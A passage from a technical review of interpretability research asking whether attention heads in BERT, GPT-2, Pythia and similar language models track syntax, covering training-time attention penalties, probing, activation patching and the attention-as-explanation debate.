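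They checked whether their way of measuring had caused the jumps. Accuracy can rise suddenly even when a model improves smoothly, because an answer only counts once it passes a threshold. But the jumps remained when they used the attention weight on the correct word instead of the strongest link, and relative probabilities instead of BLiMP accuracy. The jumps also remained when they plotted the results against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps.

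The jump at the structure onset wasn't specific to grammar, though. Scores also jumped on most GLUE tasks, a set of language-understanding tests for which the model gets extra training, and accuracy fell on a few of the BLiMP tests. The head score has no positional baseline, so heads that attend to the next word could account for part of its rise.

### Why the rise is so abrupt

Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models on fixed amounts of text and followed some of them through training. With 60,000 sequences, the head score rose abruptly and the loss dropped at the same time, but with 5,000 the score never jumped. Learning rates from half to four times the usual rate gave the same pattern.

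To explain it, they analysed a much simpler system mathematically: a single attention layer that has to find one informative token among random ones. Let m measure how closely a head's learned direction matches the feature that marks the informative token. When training starts from very small weights and always uses new examples, m at first grows exponentially with training time τ:

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\, e^{C\tau}$$

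Here C depends on how quickly the loss falls as a head starts to learn the feature. If m starts at .001 and C is 1, m reaches only .007 by time 2, but .055 by time 4 and .15 by time 5. The head learns at the same relative rate throughout, but almost all of the visible change comes at the end.

For a fixed dataset, Catteau and colleagues found a corresponding threshold in the number of examples, below which the best solution does not use the feature. In the limit they analysed, both the threshold and the time to specialise are proportional to 1/C, so a jump during training may partly reflect how many examples the model has seen.

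Under this account, any useful feature could emerge suddenly, grammatical or not, so the sudden jump is not evidence that the heads track syntax. The simple system learns stronger features before weaker ones, whereas the small BERT models learned the four most common relations together.

### Penalising the links during training

To test whether grammar depends on the heads, Chen and colleagues changed what the model was rewarded for. They parsed training text automatically and added a term to the loss:

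$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h}\, A^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h}\, A^{h}_{ji}$$

The first part is the usual loss on hidden words, and D(x_i) is the set of dependents of word i. For each edge, γ is the largest weight that any of the model's 144 heads gives it in one direction plus the largest that any head gives it in the other. If the largest weight from "dog" to "chased" is .70 and the largest from "chased" to "dog" is .60, γ is 1.30.

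Training lowers the total loss, so a positive λ pushes these weights down and a negative λ pushes them up. For suppression, λ was only .001, but a sequence of 512 tokens might contain 400 edges. If γ averaged 1.30, the formula would add .52 to a loss of about 1.8.

The penalty discourages specialised heads more than it blocks syntactic information. Because γ uses only the largest weight in each direction, 144 heads that each put .10 on an edge in both directions would incur a penalty of only .20 for that edge, even though their combined attention would be large.

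Chen and colleagues trained three models for each setting. The table gives the averages after 100,000 steps, followed by those after 300,000.

| Setting | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 / 1.55 | .74 / .74 | .74 / .75 |
| Links rewarded throughout | 2.39 / 2.17 | .59 / .63 | .74 / .77 |
| Links penalised throughout | 2.02 / 1.76 | .69 / .73 | .67 / .62 |
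| Links penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 / 1.55 | .74 / .75 | .75 / .76 |

Under the lasting penalty, neither onset was clearly visible, and BLiMP accuracy ended 13 points below that of ordinary training. Chen and colleagues conclude that suppression prevents complex grammatical abilities from emerging. That conclusion is a little strong, because chance accuracy on BLiMP is .50, and the suppressed models still beat it by about half as much as the ordinary models did. The size of the 13-point gap is also uncertain, because the two averages at 300,000 steps each have a standard error of .05.

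Rewarding attention between syntactic partners improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later. It also hurt GLUE scores but not BLiMP scores. Increasing this attention beyond what a model develops by itself evidently isn't useful in general, and it improved grammar little or not at all.

The figures in the table suggest that the penalty doesn't lower BLiMP accuracy just by making the model worse overall. The models with rewarded links had the highest loss of all but did as well on BLiMP as the ordinary ones. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had almost the same loss and GLUE score (1.76 and .73) as the ordinary models had after 100,000 (1.77 and .74), but their BLiMP accuracy was .62 instead of .74. With only three runs per setting, this comparison isn't conclusive.

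### Penalising them only at the start

The suppressed models' loss first dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were learning an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntax-tracking heads.

To identify the strategy, Chen and colleagues had the models predict a hidden word in text fragments of various lengths. The suppressed models improved first on long fragments and only later on shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on distance, and the nearest words no longer received most of it. The researchers suggest that these models relied on the content of the wider passage rather than on local structure.

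If the two strategies compete, holding back the heads for a short time might let the model benefit from both. Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps worked best. It made the heads appear sooner and gave a slightly lower loss after 100,000 steps than ordinary training. By 300,000 steps the advantage had gone, so brief suppression seems to speed up training rather than produce a better model.

Removing the penalty at around 6,000 steps, during the alternative transition, produced the worst models on every measure. When the penalty was kept on much longer, head scores never jumped, even after it was removed.

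In the cases where the jump occurred, BLiMP accuracy consistently rose after it, whether the jump came early or late. This is stronger evidence than the timing in ordinary training, because the experimenters changed when the jump occurred and the rise in accuracy shifted with it. The evidence would be stronger still if the penalty affected only syntax-tracking heads.

### Why better-matching models aren't better at grammar

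If grammar depends on these heads, one might expect models whose heads match parse trees more closely to do better on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues checked this with MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds. They found no significant correlation between the head score and either BLiMP accuracy or the loss. (The R² values they print, −317 and −2821, can't come from an ordinary regression line fitted to the same data, for which R² lies between 0 and 1, so their scatter plots are a better guide.)

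This is compatible with the suppression result if a model needs the heads only up to a certain level. All 25 models had ordinary training and presumably passed that level, so the remaining differences in head score would have little effect on grammar. The penalty takes a model well below that level. This explanation also fits the findings that rewarding the links didn't clearly raise BLiMP accuracy and that, in models trained with the reward, the capabilities onset came before the head score had levelled off.

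But we would also expect no correlation if the heads were a by-product of training and the penalty did its damage in some other way. There could still be a weak relationship, since with 25 models a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result does mean that a higher head score is no reason to expect one BERT to be better at grammar than another.

### Decoder-only models

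Aoyama and Wilcox found a similar jump in GPT-2 models they trained themselves and in the published checkpoints of Pythia. When the jump occurs depends on whether one counts training updates or tokens. The approximate numbers of updates, and BERT's number of tokens, are calculated from the batch sizes.

| Model | Tokens seen at the jump | Weight updates at the jump |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | About 2.6 billion | About 20,000 |
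| GPT-2 with two layers | 16 to 64 million | About 4,000 to 16,000 |
| Pythia | About 512 million | About 250 |

GPT-2 reaches the jump after the fewest tokens, but it takes far more updates than Pythia, which uses about 2 million tokens per update. Aoyama and Wilcox also found that changing GPT-2's batch size shifted the jump, so its timing seems to depend on both the number of tokens and the number of updates.

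In Pythia, BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after the jump. In GPT-2, it began rising at about 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million while the heads formed, and then rose again. So models can do some of what BLiMP measures without these heads, at least when they have two layers.

Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, form at about the same time as syntax-tracking heads in the two-layer GPT-2, so timing can't show which kind of head the later improvement depends on. The timing is easier to separate in Pythia, where BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply at around 512 million training tokens, while the ability to use earlier context improved most between 1 and 2 billion.

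In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama-style models for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. They divided BLiMP items by whether the phrase that decides the grammatical choice had appeared word for word in the training text. On five types of grammatical test, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on items whose deciding phrase they had seen than on the others.

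Over the same period, attention increased from the word that decides the answer to the earlier word that determines its form, such as from a verb to its subject. A few heads accounted for most of the increase, and these heads differed between types of test. This fits the idea that heads specialise as the model moves from remembered phrases to general rules. But the comparison starts at step 100, when a model has learned very little, so many other attention patterns must have strengthened too. Muckatira and colleagues didn't disable the heads to see whether accuracy depended on them.

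Aoyama and Wilcox intervened by training two-layer GPT-2 models with a syntactic penalty based on that of Chen and colleagues. With a penalty weight (λ) of .001, the head score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With λ at .01, it hardly rose at all. From the point where the heads normally form, BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. The suppression result therefore isn't limited to BERT or to predicting masked words.

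### Reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how people read. Readers slow down at unexpected words, so a language model's surprisal for a word, the negative logarithm of its probability, helps to predict how long people will spend on it. To measure how much it helps, researchers fit one regression to reading times using features such as word length and frequency, fit another that also includes surprisal, and subtract the log-likelihoods:

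$$\Delta \text{LL} = \text{LL}_{\text{with surprisal}} - \text{LL}_{\text{without surprisal}}$$

During training, ΔLL first rises and then often falls, even though the model keeps improving at predicting text. Earlier work had put the peak at about 2 billion tokens, but Aoyama and Wilcox found that its timing varied with when specialised heads formed. In three of four reading-time datasets, models whose heads formed earlier also peaked earlier. The exception was MECO, which has known data errors. In a GPT-2 without attention layers, ΔLL never declined.

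To test whether particular heads were responsible, they then disabled one head at a time in five models, at five checkpoints each, and measured the change in ΔLL for each of the four collections. They correlated these changes with how well each head matched dependency edges, and separately with how strongly it behaved like an induction head. That gave 200 correlations, of which about ten should be significant at the 5% level by chance.

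More did, but disabling heads that matched edges tended to improve the fit in GPT-2 and worsen it in Pythia. Aoyama and Wilcox report that no correlation stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

That conclusion seems right for syntax-tracking heads but is puzzling for induction heads. The strongest example in Pythia-70M is a correlation of .70 across 48 heads, and a standard test would give it a p-value far below even the corrected threshold of .00025. The safest reading is that individual syntax-tracking heads have no reliable link to the decline, while induction heads remain a possible cause in some Pythia models.

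Preventing the syntax-tracking heads from forming had a clearer effect. At the end of training, models trained with the syntactic penalty generally fitted reading times better than ordinary ones, though for many the fit still declined somewhat. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the formation of specialised heads changes what the model learns afterwards, rather than adding a few harmful parts that could be removed. Another possible explanation is that other heads take over when one is missing. In either case, disabling heads one by one in a trained model can miss effects that appear when the heads never form.

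### Training on altered English

Yang and colleagues changed the training text instead of the attention. They altered the function words, such as "the", "of" and "is", in about 76 million words of Wikipedia, then trained GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, on the altered text. They count 116 function words in English. They altered BLiMP in the same way and left out tests in which the function word itself decides the answer.

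They also identified the head that attended most to function words in each type of BLiMP test. The distribution of these top heads across test types has low entropy if the same few heads rank first on most tests. An entropy of 2.74 bits corresponds to about seven equally common heads, and 4.02 bits to about 16. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Function words in the training text | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Entropy (bits) |
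|---|---|---|
| As in ordinary English | 72.7 | 2.74 |
| Reduced to 5, one per category | 70.9 | 2.87 |
| Expanded to about 1,200 invented words | 69.7 | 3.53 |
| Moved next to their parent | 69.7 | 4.02 |
| Chosen according to the following word | 67.4 | 3.60 |
| Shuffled at random | 67.0 | 3.64 |
| Removed | 60.7 | not measured |

Removing function words lowered the score by 12 points overall. The drop was 30.6 points for irregular verb forms, but there was none for matching "himself" or "herself" to the right noun. Part of the overall drop probably comes from the altered language rather than from poorer learning. For example, a BLiMP item might test whether a model prefers "Anna hid the cats" to "Anna hidden the cats". In a language without auxiliaries, "Anna had hidden the cats" becomes "Anna hidden the cats", so the sentence that BLiMP counts as wrong is now grammatical.

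The conditions that keep the function words in place avoid this problem in many tests, and they lower scores less. Shuffling the function words lowered the score by 5.7 points, almost twice as much as moving or multiplying them. The most important factor is apparently that each function word reliably goes with a certain kind of phrase.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that heads specialise in function words when those words behave as they do in real English. This holds on average, but the result is less stable than the paper suggests. Attention entropy for ordinary English was 2.05 and 2.47 bits in two runs but 3.71 in the third, where three of the five altered versions had lower entropy. Specialisation also doesn't track grammatical performance very closely. Models trained on text with function words moved next to their parents had the most scattered attention, yet they did better on BLiMP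 than models trained on shuffled words.

When Yang and colleagues deleted function words from the test sentences, the models trained on ordinary English lost the most accuracy and those trained on text with disrupted associations lost the least. Models therefore seem to rely more on function words when those words were more informative in training. But because the experiment manipulates words and treats the specialised heads as an outcome, it can't show that the heads cause the better grammar.

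### Is the damage specific to syntax?

The evidence that grammar depends on these heads therefore comes mostly from the syntactic penalty, which applies to dependency edges, and these join words that matter to each other for many reasons. About half of the edges in English join neighbours, according to Hoover and colleagues. A head that always attended to the next word would incur the penalty on all of those edges, and it would need information about where they were to avoid only them. The easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to weaken attention to neighbours everywhere. This is consistent with the suppressed BERT models, in which the nearest words lost most of their share of attention.

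A model that makes less use of neighbouring words will have trouble with word order and agreement whether or not it had anything like a parse tree. In GPT-2, copying could also suffer, because induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous word. Aoyama and Wilcox don't report how well the models with the syntactic penalty could copy.

Many edges also join words that help settle each other's meaning. In "river bank", "river" is a dependent of "bank" and also shows which kind of bank it is. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed Pythia models through training and found heads, especially in layer 3 of the 14-million-parameter version, whose attention to a disambiguating word grew as the model got better at choosing the right sense. The penalty would also apply to these heads when an edge joins the ambiguous word to the disambiguating one. Suppressing them might make sentences harder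 for the model to interpret and so lower its BLiMP score, even if its grammar were intact.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may affect some related factor, but argue that it targets syntax closely enough for the cause to be either the syntax-tracking heads or something strongly associated with them. The comparison at equal loss partly supports this, since it makes general damage an unlikely explanation. However, it can't separate attention to syntactic partners from attention to neighbours or to informative words, because each could affect BLiMP more than it affects the average loss.

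A second penalty could test whether the syntactic penalty lowers BLiMP accuracy because it suppresses syntactic attention in particular. It would apply to pairs of words that are not linked in the tree but match the real edges in number, distance and strength of association. In "The old dog chased cats", for example, "The" and "old" are adjacent but not linked. The control should leave out pairs that some grammars link, such as "sat" and "on". If it lowered accuracy as much as the syntactic penalty does, the damage would have little to do with syntax. If accuracy fell much less, that would be good evidence that the model needs attention between syntactic partners.

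The two penalties should also harm general prediction equally. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) matches harm in this way for neurons rather than heads. It compares perturbing a chosen 1% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with perturbing a different 30%, which makes the model about equally bad at predicting text. Perturbing the chosen 1% damages grammar more, and general harm can't explain the difference. For the penalties, one would adjust λ until the two sets of models had the same loss.

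Neither Chen and colleagues nor Aoyama and Wilcox ran a matched control of this kind, and nobody else appears to have published one. In the closest experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox trained models with a penalty designed to stop induction heads from forming. The penalty applies to repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not restrict attention between neighbouring words in real sentences. They report its effects on copying and reading times but not on BLiMP. Testing those models on BLiMP would require no new training and would at least show whether suppressing a different kind of specialised head does the same damage to grammar.

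## Does a match with a parse tree show that the model uses syntax?

A match with a parse tree doesn't show that the model uses syntax. A head can attend to a verb's subject every time and still pass on almost nothing from it, or pass on something that the rest of the model doesn't use. Better evidence of use comes from experiments that start with the model's behaviour and look for the heads that change it. One such experiment found three heads in Pythia 1B that help the model link a word like "who" to a later verb. It didn't compare those heads with parse trees, so the evidence of use and the evidence of a match still mostly concern different heads.

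A best-head score can show that a head's largest weight at a verb usually goes to the subject, but it tests none of the other conditions that must hold before we can say the model uses this link for grammar. The subject's vector must make up a good part of the head's output, and that part must include something relevant, such as whether the subject is plural. Later layers must use this information, and the model must make more grammatical errors without it.

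| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A head's strongest links beat a positional baseline | Its attention matches the tree |
| The linked word supplies much of the head's output | The head passes on something from that word, which is necessary for carrying information about it |
| A probe recovers the tree from attention or hidden states | The attention or the hidden states carry information about the tree |
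| Disabling a head hurts grammar more than a matched control does | The model uses the head |
| Replacing a head's output with its output from another sentence changes the prediction | The model uses what the head passes on, whether or not its attention matches a tree |

### Weight is not contribution

A large weight on a short value vector adds little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this measurable by writing the head's output for token i as a sum with one term for each token it attends to:

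$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, W^V and b^V turn it into a value vector, and W^O is the head's share of the matrix that combines the heads. The contribution of token j is the length, or norm, of its term:

$$\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose a head at "dog" puts .70 of its attention on "chased" and .20 on "old". Suppose also that f is (0.3, 0.4) for "chased", which has length 0.5, and (2.4, 3.2) for "old", which has length 4. Then "chased" contributes .70 × 0.5 = .35 to the head's output, and "old" contributes .20 × 4 = .80. Under the strongest-link rule, this head would count as matching the subject edge, although "old" contributes more than twice as much to its output as "chased" does.

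Such extreme differences are probably uncommon between ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that, in an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean. For "old" to overtake "chased" in the example, its vector would have to be more than 3.5 times as long as the vector for "chased". If the attention weights were .40 and .35, a much smaller difference in length would be enough.

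The separator is the main exception. Across BERT's heads, larger weights on it tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −.69), so it contributed far less than its weights suggest. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing to pass on. For words other than special tokens, commas and full stops, weight and length were almost unrelated (−.06).

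Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. Rarity had a rank correlation of .75 with vector length but only .06 with attention weight. A weight of .70 on "the" therefore tends to contribute less than the same weight on a noun. This hardly affects BERT's determiner heads, in which "the" attends to the noun. In a decoder, the noun has to attend to "the", so if GPT-2 also has shorter vectors for common words, its determiner links may contribute less than their weights suggest.

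The best-head scores for BERT, GPT-2 and Llama are all based on weights alone. Rescoring the heads with norms would be easy, and there is some reason to expect different scores. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in German-to-English translation models to work out which German word each English word translates, and norms were more accurate than weights.

Still, a norm measures only the size of a word's contribution. Two long vectors can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may have no effect on later layers if it points in a direction they don't use. A high norm on the subject would rule out the possibility that a subject head passes on almost nothing, but it wouldn't show that the model uses what the head passes on.

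### The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers debated a similar question, whether attention weights explain a text classifier's decisions. In many of these classifiers, a recurrent network processed the text, then a single attention layer weighted the words before the final decision. People often presented the weights as an explanation, for example by highlighting "brilliant" in a positive film review.

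In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output. They also found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. They tested models that sort questions by topic or predict review ratings. For one type of model, which weights whole sentences at its last step, they compared zeroing the largest weight with zeroing a random one. On each of four datasets, the decision stayed the same both times in 84% to 90% of cases. In 8% to 12% of cases, zeroing the largest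 weight changed the decision but zeroing the random one did not.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the model's decision changed. Removing items in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than removing them in random order. But in ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, a gradient-based order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

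The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), argues, among other objections, that some of the datasets don't require attention at all. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from .964 to .960 on one set of news articles, but from .775 to .706 on predicting diabetes from hospital records. If a model does just as well with uniform attention, it is no surprise that its weights can be changed freely.

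Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They therefore trained models to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one of these models matched the original's F1 (.905 against .902), so very different weights can support the same decisions.

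These alternative weights were less useful, though, when they guided a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. That network scored .700 with the alternative weights, .863 with uniform weights and .905 with the original weights, which had evidently picked out informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can offer a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to people, without being a faithful account of how the model decided.

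#### What carries over to pretrained models

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies fully here. A match with a parse tree shows that the links make sense to a linguist, which is a form of plausibility.

The finding that large weights may not matter probably applies even more to pretrained models. A classifier's only attention layer feeds directly into its decision, whereas BERT-base has 144 heads in 12 layers, and each token's vector also passes between layers by a path that bypasses the heads. If one head stops attending to the subject, another may supply the same information. In both kinds of model, the weighted vectors already mix information from several words.

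Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights applies less well to language models. For a 179-word film review, the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output number. A language model outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so far fewer changes to the weights would preserve its whole output. Many more changes would preserve its BLiMP results, however, because the same sentence in each pair only has to remain the more probable one.

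Training a model with uniform attention shows whether it needs learned attention weights to do the task. Sashida and colleagues flattened heads after training, which shows whether an existing model depends on them. A model could do badly when its heads are flattened after training but do well when trained with uniform attention, because training gives it a chance to find another solution. Chen and colleagues' penalty acts during training, so it is closer to training with uniform attention.

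### A readable tree need not predict good grammar

If a model uses the tree that a probe finds in it, we might expect models whose trees are easier for probes to recover to be better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders. The probes read hidden states rather than attention, so the results are only indirect evidence about heads that track syntax.

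They trained three probes on automatically parsed news text. One was the structural probe, which learns distances between words, and another was a variant that rotates and rescales the hidden states. The third chose a parent for each word. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair and fitted a line across the models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{attachment score}$$

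| Probe | Slope (β₁) | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | .133 | .117 | .049 |
| Rotated variant | .127 | .157 | .035 |
| Parent-choosing | .000 | .998 | −.033 |

With the structural probe, a model whose trees are 10 points more accurate would be expected to score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and that slope could easily be due to chance. For subject-verb agreement, the slope was slightly negative.

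Of BLiMP's 13 groups of tests, only anaphor agreement, as in "girls ... themselves", showed a significant relationship, and only with two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about that result because a control probe, trained to recover word meanings rather than trees, also predicted accuracy on one group (irregular verb forms).

For the hardest tests of agreement and of links between question words and verbs, they also identified the critical edge, such as the one from the subject to the verb, and checked whether the structural probe found it in the same items that the model got right. In three of the four tests, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

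A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model and the probe each succeed. If a model gets half of the pairs right and the probe's success is unrelated to the model's, they will match 50% of the time, however often the probe finds the edge. If both succeed on 90% of items, they will match 82% of the time by chance. The 40% to 60% range is roughly what unrelated outcomes would give on tests where the model's accuracy is near chance. The correlation between the two outcomes within each model would be more informative.

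Comparing whole trees gave a similar result. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 tests had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for the items they got right than for those they got wrong.

#### The case for probing

The results show no clear relationship, but they don't rule out a modest one. An adjusted R² of .049 across 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about .28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −.07 to .57. Several of the models also come from the same family, so the real uncertainty is larger.

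Beyond some point, a more accurate tree may also not improve a model's grammar. Differences in BLiMP scores could then come from vocabulary, training data or how the model handles rare constructions. This could also explain why Chen and colleagues found that head scores didn't predict how well 25 BERTs handled grammar. A linear probe measures how easily a simple tool can extract the tree, but the model's own layers may extract it differently.

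The best reply is that probing can guide an intervention. A researcher can use a probe to find the direction in a hidden state that represents the tree, move the hidden state along it, and see whether the model's prediction changes as the new tree implies. For example, in "The dogs by the gate ...", an edit to the hidden state that makes "gate" the subject should make a singular verb more likely. Agarwal and colleagues made no such interventions, but they cite an earlier study in which interventions had predictable effects, though not consistently across models or probes.

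Without an intervention, probing supports only the claim that a model carries information about the tree. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 studies with probes reported success, with no substantial differences between syntactic phenomena, even though models clearly perform better on some of these phenomena than on others. They take this as further evidence that successful probing isn't a reliable measure of whether a model uses the information.

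### Heads that link a question word to its verb

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the object of "liked" is "who", which comes earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an ordinary object after "liked", such as "her". A model can predict what follows "liked" only if information about the earlier word has reached the position of "liked".

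Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the heads that move this information. Their method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence with "that" and save the output of one head at "liked".
2. Run it on the sentence with "who", but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the prediction shifts from a full stop towards "her".

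Their score for filler-gap sentences is equivalent, when averaged over swaps in both directions, to

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{stop})}{p(\text{her})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{her})}{p'(\text{stop})}\right)$$

where p is the probability before the swap and p′ the probability after it. Suppose the full stop starts at .30 and "her" at .03, a ratio of 10. If the swap changes them to .20 and .04, the ratio drops to 5 and the score is log 2, or about .69. A head that makes no difference scores 0.

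The study tested three sizes of Pythia and two of Gemma 3 on seven filler-gap constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"). In Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, the same three stood out across the constructions: heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, counting from 0. A control task about capital cities, with a similar distance between the key words, gave a different pattern. The three heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences from the English Web Treebank. The other models also had a few heads that were shared across constructions.

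There was no such shared set for polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. For example, "No student has liked any ..." is fine, but "The student has liked any ..." isn't. The heads and layers that mattered varied across eight types of context. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because polarity items depend on meaning as well as syntax.

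Kumon and Yanaka checked whether the three heads matter outside these sentences by multiplying the heads' outputs by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and running BLiMP again. Strengthening the heads raised accuracy on most filler-gap tests that weren't already near the maximum, including types of gap that the original sentences didn't contain. Accuracy also rose noticeably in several other categories, including polarity items and quantifiers. Agreement accuracy rose only when a phrase or clause came between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help to track hierarchical structure in general, not just filler-gap links. But they don't appear to have scaled three other heads for comparison, so it is unclear how much the gains depend on these particular heads.

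The swaps give direct evidence of use, more specific than that from Sashida and colleagues' flattening of a tenth of all heads, but they don't show that the heads' attention matches a tree. A swap replaces a head's whole output, so its effect could come from the attention weights or the value vectors. For example, a head at "liked" might attend to the word that opens the clause in both sentences, but pass on a different vector for "who" than for "that". Its attention weights would then be the same with or without a gap.

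One could test this by scoring the three heads against UD trees. In the example, UD links "who" to "liked" as its object, so a head that attends from "liked" to "who" would match the tree. The test would have to score objects that come before their verbs separately, because they are rare in English and would have little effect on an overall score for obj. If the heads matched these edges much more often than a positional baseline, they would be among the few heads with evidence both that they match the tree and that the model uses them.

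Match and use may also develop at different times during training. Aoyama and Wilcox found that head scores in Pythia jump after about 250 weight updates. In Pythia 1B, the effect of swapping hidden states in embedded questions like the example kept growing until around update 4,000. For pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is ..."), which are about 15 times rarer, the effect was still below its final level at update 10,000. The effects of single heads grew faster, but Kumon and Yanaka examined no checkpoint before update 1,000, so we can't closely compare when match and use develop.

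### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Researchers can also start from the model's behaviour, without choosing heads in advance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) studies single units, each of which is one number in the vector that a layer passes on. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 units, with 1,600 in each of its 48 layers.

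In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they compared each unit's absolute activation at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of the 67 BLiMP tests, they selected the 1% of units with the largest standardised difference. The selections were stable. When they split the sentence pairs in half and selected units from each half separately, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the test.

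Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, with Gemma 3 4B losing 20.91 points and DeepSeek 7B only 0.76. When 5% of units were zeroed instead of 1%, zeroing random units lowered accuracy nearly as much as zeroing selected ones (12.72 points against 15.17), so the effect is specific to the selected units only when few units are zeroed. The flattening experiments may have had a similar problem.

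Tests of agreement shared more units than other tests. The table shows the average percentage of selected units that two tests share, which would be 1% by chance.

| Type of agreement | With tests of the same type | With other agreement tests | With all other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these dogs") | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject and verb ("dogs bark") | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
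| Pronoun and antecedent ("girls ... themselves") | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models. They found partly similar patterns in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar syntax shared more subject-verb agreement units (a rank correlation of .46).

However, the units may not be purely grammatical. When the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in a way that changed only the meaning, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, only slightly less than the 15.3% overlap between pronoun agreement and the other types.

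Removing the units found for one test and then rerunning that test gives evidence that the model uses those units, at least in the models whose performance drops sharply. The overlap between the units for different tests is correlational evidence, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the units for determiner agreement and then testing subject-verb agreement would show whether the model relies on the shared units.

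The results also complicate the usual argument for syntax-tracking heads, which often relies on subject-verb agreement. When the researchers searched the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks separately, they found mostly feed-forward units with agreement tests, and more attention units with filler-gap and polarity tests. They suggest that attention handles long-distance dependencies and feed-forward networks handle local ones.

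Agreement still depends on attention, because a feed-forward network can compare a verb with an earlier subject only after some head has brought the subject's grammatical number to the verb. A unit that responds to an error at the end of the sentence may just reflect the result of that comparison.

### Why a head attends where it does

Parse-tree scores do not explain why a head attends to a particular word. A head might link "chased" to "dog" because "dog" is the subject, because it is the nearest noun, or because dogs often chase things. Activation patching can show that the head matters without explaining why it attends to that word.

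A method from Anthropic could help to separate these. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each token's vector into features, which are directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning, such as "first name". To find them, they train sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each vector from a small number of features. Because a head's score for two tokens, before softmax, is a product of their vectors, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

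$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b q_a k_b\; u_a^{T} W_{QK}\, u_b + \text{remainder}$$

Here u is a feature's direction, q is its strength at the attending token, k is its strength at the attended token, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder contains constant terms and anything the features don't capture.

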